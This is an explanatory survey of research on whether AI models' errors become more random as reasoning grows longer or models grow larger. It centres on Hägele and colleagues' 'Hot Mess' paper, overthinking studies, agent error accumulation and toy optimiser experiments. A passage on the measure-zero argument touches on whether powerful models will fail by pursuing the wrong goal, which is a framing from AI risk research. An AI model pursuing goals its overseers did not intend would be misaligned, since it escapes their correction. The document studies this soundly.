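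Even for models, length tracks difficulty only up to a point. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) gave two small reasoning models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, ten attempts at every problem in two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the harder MATH. The models wrote least on problems they always solved and most on problems they always failed. On MATH problems that one of them, DeepScaler, always solved, it used about 1,700 tokens if the other model also always solved them and about 2,800 if the other model sometimes failed. So DeepScaler wrote more on harder problems when it could solve them. The pattern did not hold for problems it could not solve. It wrote about 5,800 tokens on MATH problems that both models always failed, but 6,600 on those that only the other model always failed.

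A model can also keep reasoning after it has enough to answer. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut off chains of reasoning after each step and made the model answer immediately. They define a question's difficulty as the least reasoning the model needs to answer it correctly. On many questions in their tests, most of which combine text with images, the models could answer correctly with no written reasoning but still wrote many steps. Caldarella and colleagues conclude that length is a poor proxy for difficulty. A group of questions with long reasoning may therefore include easy ones on which the model is slow to stop.

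### Is the result trivial?

Some readers thought the comparison between questions had to come out this way. They argued that models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but that difficulty doesn't make a model more likely to pursue a wrong goal, so mistakes must make up a growing share of the error.

An honest mistake that the model repeats on every run counts as bias, and harder questions can also cause more of these mistakes. This argument counts them as variance, along with all other honest mistakes.

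Accuracy doesn't determine the random share either. Suppose a model has 60% accuracy on each of two groups of 100 pass/fail tasks. If it passes each task in the first group in 60% of its runs, the random share for that group is 0.6. If it always passes 60 tasks in the second group and always fails the other 40, the random share for that group is 0.

If anything, the arithmetic points the other way. On a single pass/fail task, the random share equals the pass rate, so making the task harder lowers it. For a group of tasks, the random share can't exceed the average pass rate. If accuracy drops from 90% on the short questions to 50% on the long ones, the highest possible share drops from 0.9 to 0.5. For the share to rise anyway, the short group must be far below its limit, which means that a few questions with very low pass rates must account for most of its errors. The research by Su and colleagues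 shows how the result could have been reversed. Their models wrote most on problems that they failed ten times out of ten, and on a pass/fail score those failures are entirely systematic. (The wrong answers may still have differed from each other.)

Mistakes in the answer key could also explain a rising share of random errors. Suppose the answer key is wrong for three questions in each group of 100, so the model always fails them. On the other 97, the model's pass rate is 98% in the short group and 60% in the long group.

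| Group | Random share without the three faulty questions | Random share with them |
|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Long reasoning | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The three faulty questions cause most of the errors in the short group, where the model makes few others, but have little effect in the long group. This turns a falling trend into a rising one, and a few trick questions that always fool the model would do the same. Hägele and colleagues assume that all the labels are right, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the trend comes from faulty questions. The problem is greatest where models make few real mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is known to contain many flawed tests, and OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

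Comparing different questions is therefore informative, but it does not separate the effects of reasoning length, question difficulty and answer key quality.

### Comparing runs of the same question

To compare shorter and longer runs on the same questions, Hägele and colleagues split each question's runs at their median length, so 30 runs give about 15 shorter and 15 longer ones. They then pooled the shorter runs from all questions, did the same with the longer runs, and compared the two pools. Every question appears equally often in both pools, so neither pool has harder questions or a worse answer key.

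Hägele and colleagues found that accuracy on GPQA differed only slightly between shorter and longer runs, but a much larger share of the error was random in the longer runs. The result was similar on SWE-bench, where they split the runs by number of actions. They describe the increase as a spike.

Similar accuracy with a higher random share puts a strong constraint on what happened. For pass/fail tasks, the variance is the sum of p(1 − p), or Σp − Σp². If two pools have the same accuracy, Σp is the same in both, and so is the error. The pool with the higher random share must have the smaller Σp². That happens when the pass rates are closer together. Here is an example with two questions:

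| Runs | Pass rate on question 1 | Pass rate on question 2 | Accuracy | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Long | 0.7 | 0.3 | 50% | 0.42 |
| Long, if it only did harm | 0.7 | 0 | 35% | 0.16 |

In the middle row, longer runs sometimes fail the question that short runs always pass and sometimes pass the one that short runs always fail, so overall accuracy stays the same. If longer runs only turned right answers into wrong ones, as in the last row, the random share would also rise, but accuracy would drop. The published result looks more like the middle row. When a model reasons for unusually long, its answer is harder to predict from its usual answer to that question, and may be better or worse.

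This reading is safest for SWE-bench, where each test either passes or fails. On GPQA, the main results use the probabilities that models state for each option, so runs could differ more in confidence without choosing different answers. The GPQA runs also used ten different sets of solved examples, and a set that makes a model reason for longer may also change its answer. On SWE-bench, runs that hit the message or time limit count as having changed nothing. These runs are likely to fall in the longer half, where a mixture of completed and interrupted attempts would look like random error.

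#### Short arguments may lead to fewer answers

One critic of the paper pointed out that the pattern might come from the questions rather than the models. For many questions, a short, plausible chain of reasoning can support only one or two of the answer options, while a longer chain can support any of them.

A physics question might have an option B that follows from putting the numbers into a familiar formula, while options A, C and D each require several more steps, such as correcting for friction or noticing that the formula does not apply. Nearly all the short runs would therefore choose B, while the long runs would be spread over all four options. B would be right on some questions of this kind and wrong on others, so the short and long runs could have similar accuracy. The long runs would then have a higher random share even if longer reasoning did not make the model more erratic.

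The same could be true of software. A one-line fix takes few actions and may have only one obvious solution, while a module can be restructured in many ways. The critic doesn't dispute that long runs have more random errors, but argues that the experiment can't separate an effect of long reasoning on the model from a property of the questions that would affect any reasoner. Comparing runs that happened to be long with runs that happened to be short can't settle this, however many runs there are.

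### Telling a model to think more

Deliberately changing the length of reasoning can tell us more about causes. The paper comes closest to this with a test of reasoning budgets on GPQA, which used the same questions at every setting. For o3-mini and o4-mini, the user can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. For Sonnet 4, the team used five limits, from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens.

Larger reasoning budgets made the models more accurate and slightly lowered the random share of error in the two OpenAI models, though not in Sonnet 4. The evidence for a decrease is thin because both models came from one developer. But there was no sign of the sharp increase that appeared in runs that were long by chance.

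Higher accuracy can raise or lower the random share of error, depending on which errors disappear. For the share to fall, the larger budgets must have reduced random error relative to systematic error.

If long reasoning by itself made models erratic, larger reasoning budgets should have raised the random share of errors, but they didn't. The critic's explanation, that longer chains simply make more answers possible, has the same problem, because settings that produce longer chains should then produce more scattered answers.

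These results may be compatible because something else makes a run both long and unreliable. A model might start with a wrong approach, reach a contradiction and try again, or come up with two options that look equally good. These runs take longer, and their answers are less predictable. If this explanation is right, giving a model more time to reason would not in itself make its answers less predictable.

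Another possibility is that both effects are real. Extra reasoning may add some randomness, but a larger budget may also make the model check its work more thoroughly, which could remove more randomness than the reasoning adds. Hägele and colleagues favour better backtracking and error correction as the explanation for the budget result, but they did not test it. The companies don't publish how their budget settings work, so a higher setting may change how a model reasons as well as how much, which makes the experiment an imperfect test of length alone. It does show that errors don't always become more random when a model reasons more.

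*Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (Gan, Hao and Liu, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds for the opposite of the chance-variation result. It describes reasoning as a noisy descent towards a solution, much like the training of a neural network. In this theory, the scale of the noise is inversely proportional to the length of the chain, so doubling the number of steps halves the noise. The theory assumes that a longer chain divides the descent into smaller steps. That may resemble what a model does with a larger budget, but it poorly describes a run that is long because the model started again. The theorem also treats sentences as points in a continuous space, which is a large simplification.

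#### Does "Wait" show a model correcting itself?

Reasoning models often write "Wait" before they reconsider something. To look for error correction, Hägele and colleagues counted how often the word occurred in the Qwen3 models' reasoning, relative to the reasoning's length. On GPQA, this ratio had no clear relation to the random share of error. On MMLU, the random share was higher on questions where "Wait" was more frequent, and the relation was similar across model sizes. The team suggests that this may reflect overcautious self-review, but models could equally write "Wait" more often on questions where they are uncertain. The team did not analyse the structure of the reasoning, and a word count can't separate useful corrections from empty ones.

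Ghosal and colleagues, whose experiment the paper discusses, extended models' reasoning by inserting extra "Wait" tokens and found that the outputs varied more. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Two models worked on olympiad-level mathematics problems with a long, distracting input in their context, and their chains of reasoning were shorter than usual. When the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of these chains, both models reasoned for longer and gave more correct answers. The benefit was greater if the researchers had also removed the distracting input.

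Longer reasoning can make a model's answers more varied or better, depending on the model and how it uses the extra length. In the *Reasoning Shift* experiment, the original reasoning had been cut short, which left more room for improvement. The experiment measured only accuracy, so we can't tell whether the remaining errors were more or less random.

### What research on overthinking adds

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "overthinking" to mean long, redundant reasoning that may make answers worse. It reports that wrong answers often have longer reasoning chains than right ones, and that performance often rises and then falls as chains get longer.

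Many of these findings have the same weakness as the comparison between questions. In *Know When to Stop* (2026), for instance, a small Nemotron model attempted each problem from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition 32 times, and accuracy fell steadily as responses got longer. The analysis pooled responses to all the problems, so the longest responses may have come from the hardest problems. A more useful result from the same paper is that wrong responses contained more unproductive self-reflection than right responses of similar length, so accuracy is related to the content of a response as well as its length.

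*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that, on three tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, wrong answers clustered among extremely long responses. The clustering was clearest on the most complex test and weakest on ToMBench, which the paper ranks as the least complex. The paper suggests that complexity triggers these failures. The trend fits that view, but the tests also differ in other ways.

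Su and colleagues control for difficulty by ranking the ten responses to each question from shortest to longest. On MATH, one of their models was most accurate in its second-shortest responses and the other in its shortest. On GSM8K, the best ranks were the fourth-shortest and the second-shortest. Beyond those ranks, accuracy declined. This differs from the GPQA result, where the longer half of the runs was about as accurate as the shorter half. However, Su and colleagues used much smaller models and limited responses to 8,000 tokens. Wrong responses on MATH averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so the limit probably cut some of them off before they reached an answer. If so, part of the decline comes from the limit rather than from bad reasoning.

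#### Leaving a correct answer behind

Caldarella and colleagues asked models for an answer after each step of a run. In some runs, the model would have answered correctly at some point but finished with a wrong answer, which they call harmful overthinking. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, this happened on 6.6% to 14.2% of questions, depending on the model. Stopping every run at its first correct answer would have raised accuracy by an average of nearly ten percentage points across their tests.

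This is an upper limit that no real system could reach, because finding the first correct answer requires the answer key. It also counts lucky guesses. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a question with four options and makes a new random guess at each of ten steps. It will hit the right option at least once 94% of the time, and 69% of its runs will count as harmful overthinking.

Caldarella and colleagues found harmful overthinking on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-form ones. If models were only abandoning lucky guesses, the multiple-choice rate should be higher, because a random guess at a free-form answer is almost never right. The two sets contained different questions, so the gap may not be entirely due to the format. But the result suggests that models sometimes abandon answers for which they had real support. Multiple-choice tests such as GPQA may also understate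 how much models change their minds in open-ended work.

Harmful overthinking could help explain why long runs are less predictable. A model gives different answers to the same question if one run stops at the right answer and another continues until it switches to a wrong one. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) used 16 runs per question from each of six models and tested the answers repeatedly during each run. On average, 64.3% of a run's thinking came after its measured accuracy first peaked. Much of that may have been harmless repetition, because the figure includes runs that reached their best accuracy early and stayed there. But the amount of overthinking varied substantially between runs of the same model on the same question, which is consistent with this explanation.

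But overthinking can produce systematic errors too. If every run finds the right answer and then drifts to the same wrong one, the model's final answers have no variance. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models become less accurate when they reason for longer, and identified five ways this happens. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the runs gave the same wrong answer or different ones. Most overthinking research reports only accuracy and length, so it shows that long reasoning can go wrong but provides little evidence about what share of the errors is random.

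#### When is the answer decided?

Longer reasoning does not necessarily keep the outcome open for longer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) studied how four models decide whether to comply with a request. The researchers took eight chains of reasoning for each prompt, cut them at different points, and had the model continue several times from each cut. They measured how much the outcomes varied on a scale where 1 is an even split. With 20% of the reasoning kept, the variation was already below 0.2, meaning that about 19 out of 20 continuations agreed, and it fell further as more was kept.

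That further fall is almost inevitable, since fixing more of a chain leaves less to chance. It also doesn't measure agreement between separate chains. After a few sentences, one chain may be firmly headed for a refusal and another for compliance. The early commitment is more informative, because it suggests that on decisions like these, most of the randomness between runs enters near the beginning and a long chain mostly continues in the direction it has already taken.

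### Newer models and longer tasks

In a reply to critics, Sohl-Dickstein called the link between task length and error-incoherence "extremely robust". This is fair for the models the paper tested on GPQA and SWE-bench, where the link held both between questions and between runs. The link is less certain for newer models or much longer tasks.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on a different kind of consistency. For example, a model might have to judge how likely a claim is, given reports from a source that may be careful or careless. Potash asked the model for this probability directly. In separate calls, he asked how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the claim would be if the source was careful and if it was careless. If the model is consistent, its direct answer should match the probability calculated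 from its separate estimates.

Across different questions, longer reasoning went with larger mismatches in Claude Haiku 5.5 and smaller ones in GPT-6.1 Sol. When Potash compared differently worded versions of the same question, reasoning length had no detectable relation to the mismatch in any of the seven models (correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.13). This doesn't contradict the GPQA results, because agreement between related probabilities is different from agreement between repeated runs, and a model can be consistently wrong. But it does show that a link between reasoning length and inconsistency doesn't hold for every language model, and that a link found by comparing different questions can disappear when the question is held fixed.

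The longest tasks in *The Hot Mess of AI* were also short by today's standards. A SWE-bench run could last at most an hour and 250 messages, and reasoning on GPQA took place in a single response. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These times aren't directly comparable, because an agent may need far less time than a person, but the newer tasks involve many more decisions that depend on earlier ones. Measurements that stop after an hour can't show whether the upward trend would continue over such tasks. If it did, nearly all failures would eventually be random, but it could also level off, or reverse if agents get better at noticing and repairing their mistakes.

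## Why would randomness build up over a long task?

Models' errors become more random when they reason for longer. Hägele and colleagues suggest this happens because each step can add some randomness, and the variance usually accumulates over a run unless something actively corrects it. An agent often can't correct it, because many real-world actions are irreversible. The team offers this explanation as a motivating idea and did not test any mechanism.

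We would expect variance to grow over a long task, but systematic errors can accumulate too, so the random share of error rises only if variance grows faster than bias².

### Drift and noise

Suppose a model should stay at position 0 on a line. At each step, a random push moves it left or right, and a constant drift moves it a distance m to the right. The pushes are independent and average zero, with variance s². After T steps, the model's average position is Tm, so bias² is T²m². The variances of independent pushes add up, so the variance is Ts². The random share of error is therefore

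Ts² / (Ts² + T²m²) = s² / (s² + Tm²)

The random share falls as T grows because random pushes partly cancel each other, while the drift keeps adding up in the same direction. Suppose s is 1 and m is 0.1, so the drift is a tenth of the size of a typical push. The random share is then 0.91 after 10 steps, 0.5 after 100, and 0.09 after 1,000. If accumulation were the only effect, errors would become more systematic on long tasks, the reverse of what Hägele and colleagues measured.

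Correction changes how errors build up, and its effect depends on what gets corrected. *Drift No More?* (2025) models how far a language model diverges from a reference model over a conversation. Its equation adds a systematic term and a random term at each turn and subtracts the effect of corrections such as reminders. In its experiments, the divergence settled around a limited level instead of growing with every turn. If each step of the walk undoes a tenth of the distance from the target, drift and noise level off in the same way, and the random share settles at 0.84.

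Random error can keep growing as a share of total error only if something limits the systematic drift but not the noise. For example, a model might misread a task in the same way at the start of every run and then add only noise. Training may also have this effect, because an error that goes in the same direction on every run is easier to train away than one whose direction keeps changing.

An early random choice could also set the direction for the rest of a run. Its effect grows as fast as the drift, because the choice pushes the same way at every step of that run. But the effect counts as variance, because another run may go the other way.

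| What happens in the walk | Random share after 10 steps | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift and noise both build up | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Each step also undoes 10% of the distance from the target | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| No drift, but every run starts 5 to the right of the target | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Drift and noise, plus an extra drift of 0.3 to the left or right that each run picks at random | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

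### When one slip ruins the run

On many tasks, a model either succeeds or fails. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the whole run. The pass rate for a task of T steps is then 0.99ᵀ. The random share of error on a pass/fail task equals the pass rate, so it is 0.90 for 10 steps and 0.37 for 100. At 1,000 steps the model almost never succeeds, and the share is close to 0. All of these failures happen by chance, yet on long tasks the measure counts them as mostly systematic.

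The random share of error can rise with task length when a test mixes different kinds of tasks. Suppose a model always fails 10 tasks out of 100, because it lacks some piece of knowledge, and has a 1% chance of a slip per step on the other 90. If every task takes one step, the 10 impossible tasks cause most of the errors, and the random share is 0.08. It rises to 0.42 at 10 steps and 0.52 at 30, as slips cause more of the errors, then falls to 0.31 at 100 steps, because most runs of the other 90 tasks now fail too.

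A mixture like this could explain why the random share is higher on questions that take longer. It is a poor explanation, though, for the difference between long and short runs of the same question. If long runs contained more fatal slips, they would also be less accurate, but Hägele and colleagues found that long and short runs were about equally accurate.

### Different failures with the same score

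On a pass/fail score, a run that fails at step 3 and a run that fails at step 80 both get a 0, although they may have nothing else in common. If a slip at each step leads to a different wrong result, researchers could instead count every wrong result as a separate outcome. The random share would then be much higher, as these figures for a 1% chance of a slip per step show. (The KL figures use the same added 10⁻¹² as Hägele and colleagues.)

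| Measure | Random share at 10 steps | At 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Brier, with each wrong result as a separate outcome | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| KL, with each wrong result as a separate outcome | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Multiple-choice tests lie somewhere in between, because all the possible slips have to end in one of three wrong letters.

For software, the random share of the error depends on how much of the program a slip breaks. Take a program with 100 features, each with its own test, and a 1% chance of a slip on each feature. If a slip breaks only its own feature, each test passes in 99% of runs and the random share of the coverage error is 0.99. Adding more features doesn't change that share. If any slip stops the whole program from running, all the tests fail together, and the same 1% slip rate gives a random share of 0.37.

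Some failures don't come from the model's decisions. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined a public collection of failed runs by teams of agents. In 26 of the 58 runs by one hand-built team, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software produced a final answer that no agent had written. A pass/fail score doesn't separate these crashes from mistakes in reasoning.

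### Do agents' mistakes come independently?

The slip calculation assumes that every step is equally risky and that no mistake can be repaired. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls independent errors at each step a useful null model but not an empirically confirmed law.

The best evidence that errors at different steps are not independent comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers 2,518 runs on software, computer-use and science tasks, and labels every step in the software and computer-use runs as correct or incorrect. In software, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of this difference may arise because agents make many mistakes on hard tasks, whether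 or not one mistake leads to another.

At the same overall error rate, clustering leaves more runs without mistakes and puts more mistakes in each of the others. With the software rates, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If those mistakes were independent, 25% of 28-step runs would contain none, but because they cluster, about 43% would. This fits the description in *The Horizon Gap* of runs that either go well or derail badly. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found an effect in the same direction in games played by two models, where multiplying the average success rates of the steps underestimated how often a run would stay free of errors.

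Mistakes may cluster because earlier mistakes in a model's context lead it to make more, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. From a manual review of annotated agent failures, the paper estimates that something similar occurred in roughly 20% of failures on the test GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. When scored pass/fail, long tasks fail even more consistently if the slip rate rises during the run than they do at the constant 1% rate.

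Agents also rarely repair their mistakes. In Rahman and colleagues' data, only 30.5% of runs that contained a mistake still solved the task. Software agents overlooked most of their own mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problems. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong, but with less useful feedback they solved only 19%. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, later repaired 18.74% of its wrong steps on two tests of tool use, and it repaired every error in 14.19% of the runs that had any.

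Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to annotate 95 failed runs and traced each run to its first fault. Half of these faults occurred within the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

These findings support what Hägele and colleagues argue about correction, since uncorrected mistakes clearly persist. They also resemble the walk in which an early event sets the direction of a whole run. But they don't show whether that early event is random. If ten runs of a task all begin with the same wrong assumption, their errors are systematic, however long they persist. Researchers would have to compare the first mistakes in repeated runs of the same task to find out whether those mistakes are random.

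### Small errors that add up to a threshold

In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes a mathematical model of how this could happen inside a language model on repetitive tasks such as adding long numbers.

Raju and Netrapalli model how errors arise in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. At each step of a long addition, only a few digits matter, but a real model also gives the irrelevant digits a little weight. Raju and Netrapalli compare its internal result with that of a perfect model, which would ignore those digits, and treat the difference as an error vector. This vector can get longer as more tokens contribute to it. The real model picks the right token unless the vector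 exceeds a certain length.

They assume that the parts of the largest error vector in a run follow a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to the task's length, c. The accuracy is then

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where Γ is the gamma function and γ the incomplete gamma function. Only two numbers have to be fitted to the data. The first, r, represents the noise per token, and q is the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go, which is related to how many wrong tokens compete with the right one. If q is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

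The threshold gives the curve a different shape than independent slips would. This comparison uses q = 2, r = 0.0001, and a slip rate of 0.46%, which makes the two models equally accurate at length 100.

| Task length | Accuracy with a threshold | Accuracy with independent slips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

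Noise inside a model almost never causes mistakes on short tasks, because choosing a token removes any error too small to change which token is chosen. The next step then starts from an exact digit instead of a slightly wrong internal value. Writing out intermediate steps therefore corrects small errors, so the noise does not have to accumulate in the model's written reasoning.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks included reversing lists, multiplying numbers and solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The formula fitted most of the results well, while assuming that slips are independent gave a poor fit. For the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed on long sequences even though the prompt gave the models an explicit procedure. Earlier researchers had suggested that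 the models' reasoning collapsed, but Raju and Netrapalli take the result as evidence of accumulated noise.

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow one fixed procedure, its accuracy matched the formula. They also reduced errors in multiplication by having Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each number as a polynomial, which labels every digit with its place. With that prompt, Flash did better than Pro with an ordinary prompt.

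The experiments don't settle how the small errors combine. Their variance would grow in proportion to c if they were independent, like the random pushes in the walk, and in proportion to c² if they all pushed in the same direction, like the drift. Both versions fit the data about equally well, and Raju and Netrapalli chose c² mainly because it gives values of q that are easier to interpret. There is also reason to expect c², since a model uses the same attention parameters at every step and a misread early token keeps contributing errors.

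We also can't tell from their results what share of the error is random, because accuracy alone doesn't determine it. They measured accuracy over many different inputs, typically 200 for each length, and did not compare repeated runs on the same input. Temperature plays no role in their theory, because the preceding text determines the error vector. But the models reasoned before answering, and that reasoning can differ between runs.

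### Are optimisers rare?

Hägele and colleagues also make a more abstract argument for expecting random errors. A dynamical system is anything whose next state follows from its current state by some rule, such as a swinging pendulum, the weather, or a language model adding tokens to a text. An optimiser is a dynamical system whose steps make progress towards a fixed goal. They point out that optimisers have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. A line on a sheet of paper has measure zero in the same sense, because a point chosen at random on the sheet has zero probability of landing on it. They conclude that AI systems won't act as optimisers without considerable effort, and that making them do so should be no easier than giving them other properties.

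In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues add that the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For example, dividing each dimension into 10 intervals and requiring a step in the right direction from every resulting cell gives 100 constraints in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten. However, one simple rule, such as always moving downhill, can satisfy all of them, so the number of constraints is a poor guide to how hard the behaviour is to learn.

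*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls the measure-zero argument vacuous and includes a rebuttal written by Claude Opus 4.5. According to the rebuttal, systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, so by the same reasoning nobody should expect a language model to write coherent text. Training pushes systems towards useful, goal-directed behaviour rather than picking them at random, so the set of all possible systems is the wrong comparison.

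Sohl-Dickstein replied that this rebuttal "is correct, and is the point". Almost any interesting property, including optimisation, takes hard work to build into a dynamical system. He agrees that models will get better at optimising as they improve. He asks whether the remaining failures of a powerful but imperfect model will come from pursuing the wrong outcome or no consistent outcome.

The reply makes the argument more reasonable but also weaker. If pursuing a goal reliably and having the right goal both have measure zero, the argument can't establish which one training will achieve first. It also applies only to perfect optimisers. A narrow strip around the line on the paper has a positive area, and a model can be very effective while only approximating an optimiser. Researchers have to measure which of the two models learn faster.

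### Training a model to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues tried to measure this in a controlled experiment. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to imitate an optimiser, and compared how quickly bias and variance fell as the models got larger.

The optimiser's task was to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

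Here b is the lowest point and the matrix A sets the shape of the bowl. The condition number is 50, which means that the bowl curves 50 times as strongly in its steepest direction as in its flattest, forming a long, narrow valley. At each step, the optimiser moved a fixed distance of 0.005 in the direction of steepest descent. It took 4,096 steps from each of 20,000 random starting points, which produced about 80 million examples of a position and the correct next move.

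The team wrote these positions and moves as strings of digits and signs, so that the transformers could learn them by predicting the next token, as language models do. The models had from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Their training data contained only positions that the real optimiser had reached. In the test, each model ran for 2,048 steps, continuing from wherever its own moves had led, so an early error could affect everything that followed.

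The random share of error rose during the run for models of every size. It levelled off sooner in the smaller models because they got stuck once they could no longer follow the right path. Larger models followed the path for longer, and bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps reliably.

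The variance here is the scatter among runs from 4,096 different starting points. The models made no random choices, so reruns from the same point would have had zero variance, and all of the error would have been systematic.

The choice of starting points can also affect the result, because the random share can rise under this measure even for a perfect optimiser. Suppose two runs start 4 and 6 units from the lowest point, on the same side. Their average distance is 5, so bias² is 25, the variance is 1 and the random share is about 0.04. After 800 perfect steps of 0.005, each run has moved 4 units, and they are 0 and 2 units away. Bias² is now 1 and the variance is still 1, so the share has risen to 0.5, although neither run has made a mistake. If the starting points were spread evenly on both sides of the lowest point, bias² would be 0 and the share would start at 1. Comparing the models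 with the original optimiser from the same starting points would show how much of the rise comes from the models' own errors.

Every example in the experiment's training data led to the same target, so the models had no wrong goal to learn, and the critique attributes the small models' bias to a lack of ability. Both points weaken one commenter's argument that the experiment is at least some evidence that models learn the right target before they become good optimisers.

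## Do larger models make more random errors?

Larger models make fewer random errors and fewer systematic ones, so the random share of their errors can rise or fall. In the main experiment testing this, as models got larger, the random share fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. The rise is small and noisy, and critics dispute how it was reported.

### Comparing Qwen3 models of different sizes

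Hägele and colleagues compared models from the Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). The models share an architecture and can all reason before they answer, which makes them easier to compare than models from different companies. The team calls size an imperfect stand-in for intelligence.

Each model answered 5,700 MMLU questions 30 times. The team sorted the questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them on average, then split them into equal groups. Smaller models tended to reason longest about the same questions, and accuracy was lower in the groups with longer reasoning. The team therefore treats the groups as levels of difficulty.

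As models got larger, systematic error (bias²) fell at a similar rate in every group of questions. Random error (variance) fell quickly on easy questions but much more slowly on hard ones, and on the hardest group it fell more slowly than bias². The random share of error therefore dropped on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the team describes this trend as noisy.

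Accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions, even though variance fell slowly there. These results are compatible because hard questions leave more room for improvement. For example, cutting the error rate from 60% to 30% adds 30 points of accuracy and removes half the errors, while cutting it from 10% to 2.5% adds only 7.5 points but removes three quarters of them.

The rates in this experiment are the exponents of power laws, which researchers often use to describe how errors shrink as models grow. If N is the number of parameters,

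bias² ∝ N⁻ᵃ and variance ∝ N⁻ᵇ

so the ratio of variance to bias² changes in proportion to Nᵃ⁻ᵇ. The random share rises with size if a is larger than b, and falls if b is larger. This example uses invented numbers, with a = 0.5 for both groups, b = 0.7 for easy questions and b = 0.3 for hard ones.

| Questions | Parameters | Bias² | Variance | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 billion | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
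| Easy | 32 billion | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.33 |
| Hard | 1 billion | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 32 billion | 0.053 | 0.106 | 0.67 |

The larger model has less random error in both groups. Its random share is higher on hard questions only because its systematic error has shrunk even more.

### Why a better model can have a higher random share

A rising share on hard questions is not very surprising, because any improvement on a single pass/fail question raises the random share.

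The KL measure that the team used for the Qwen3 models can exaggerate this effect. These models answered with single letters, and the measure counts nearly all of the error on a question as random once the model's most common answer is right. Suppose a small model gives the right answer in 20% of runs, one wrong answer in 70%, and another in 10%. Its random share on that question is 0.38. If a larger model gives the right answer in 60% of runs and one wrong answer in 40%, it makes half as many errors, but its random share is 1.00.

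On easy questions, the random share of error fell as models got larger and more accurate. When questions are graded pass/fail, this can happen only if a growing part of the remaining failures comes from questions with low pass rates. Larger models must therefore have stopped making occasional mistakes on most easy questions faster than they fixed the few they usually got wrong.

### Other models and tests

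Hägele and colleagues repeated the Qwen3 analysis on GPQA. As model size increased, bias² again fell at similar rates across the groups, variance fell more slowly on hard questions, and the random share of error on the hardest group tended to rise.

They also tested two other families, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. On MMLU, the share for the hardest group tended to rise with model size in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3. On GPQA, it tended to rise in both.

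Gemma 3 and Llama 3 are not reasoning models, so the team had to prompt them to work step by step. On GPQA, they often copied the style of the solved examples, which contained no reasoning, so the team left the examples out. Their variance on GPQA therefore comes only from the random choice of tokens, while Qwen3's also includes the effect of different examples. Size may also affect reasoning and non-reasoning models differently. Within Qwen3, accuracy rose more steeply with size in the versions trained to reason than in the others.

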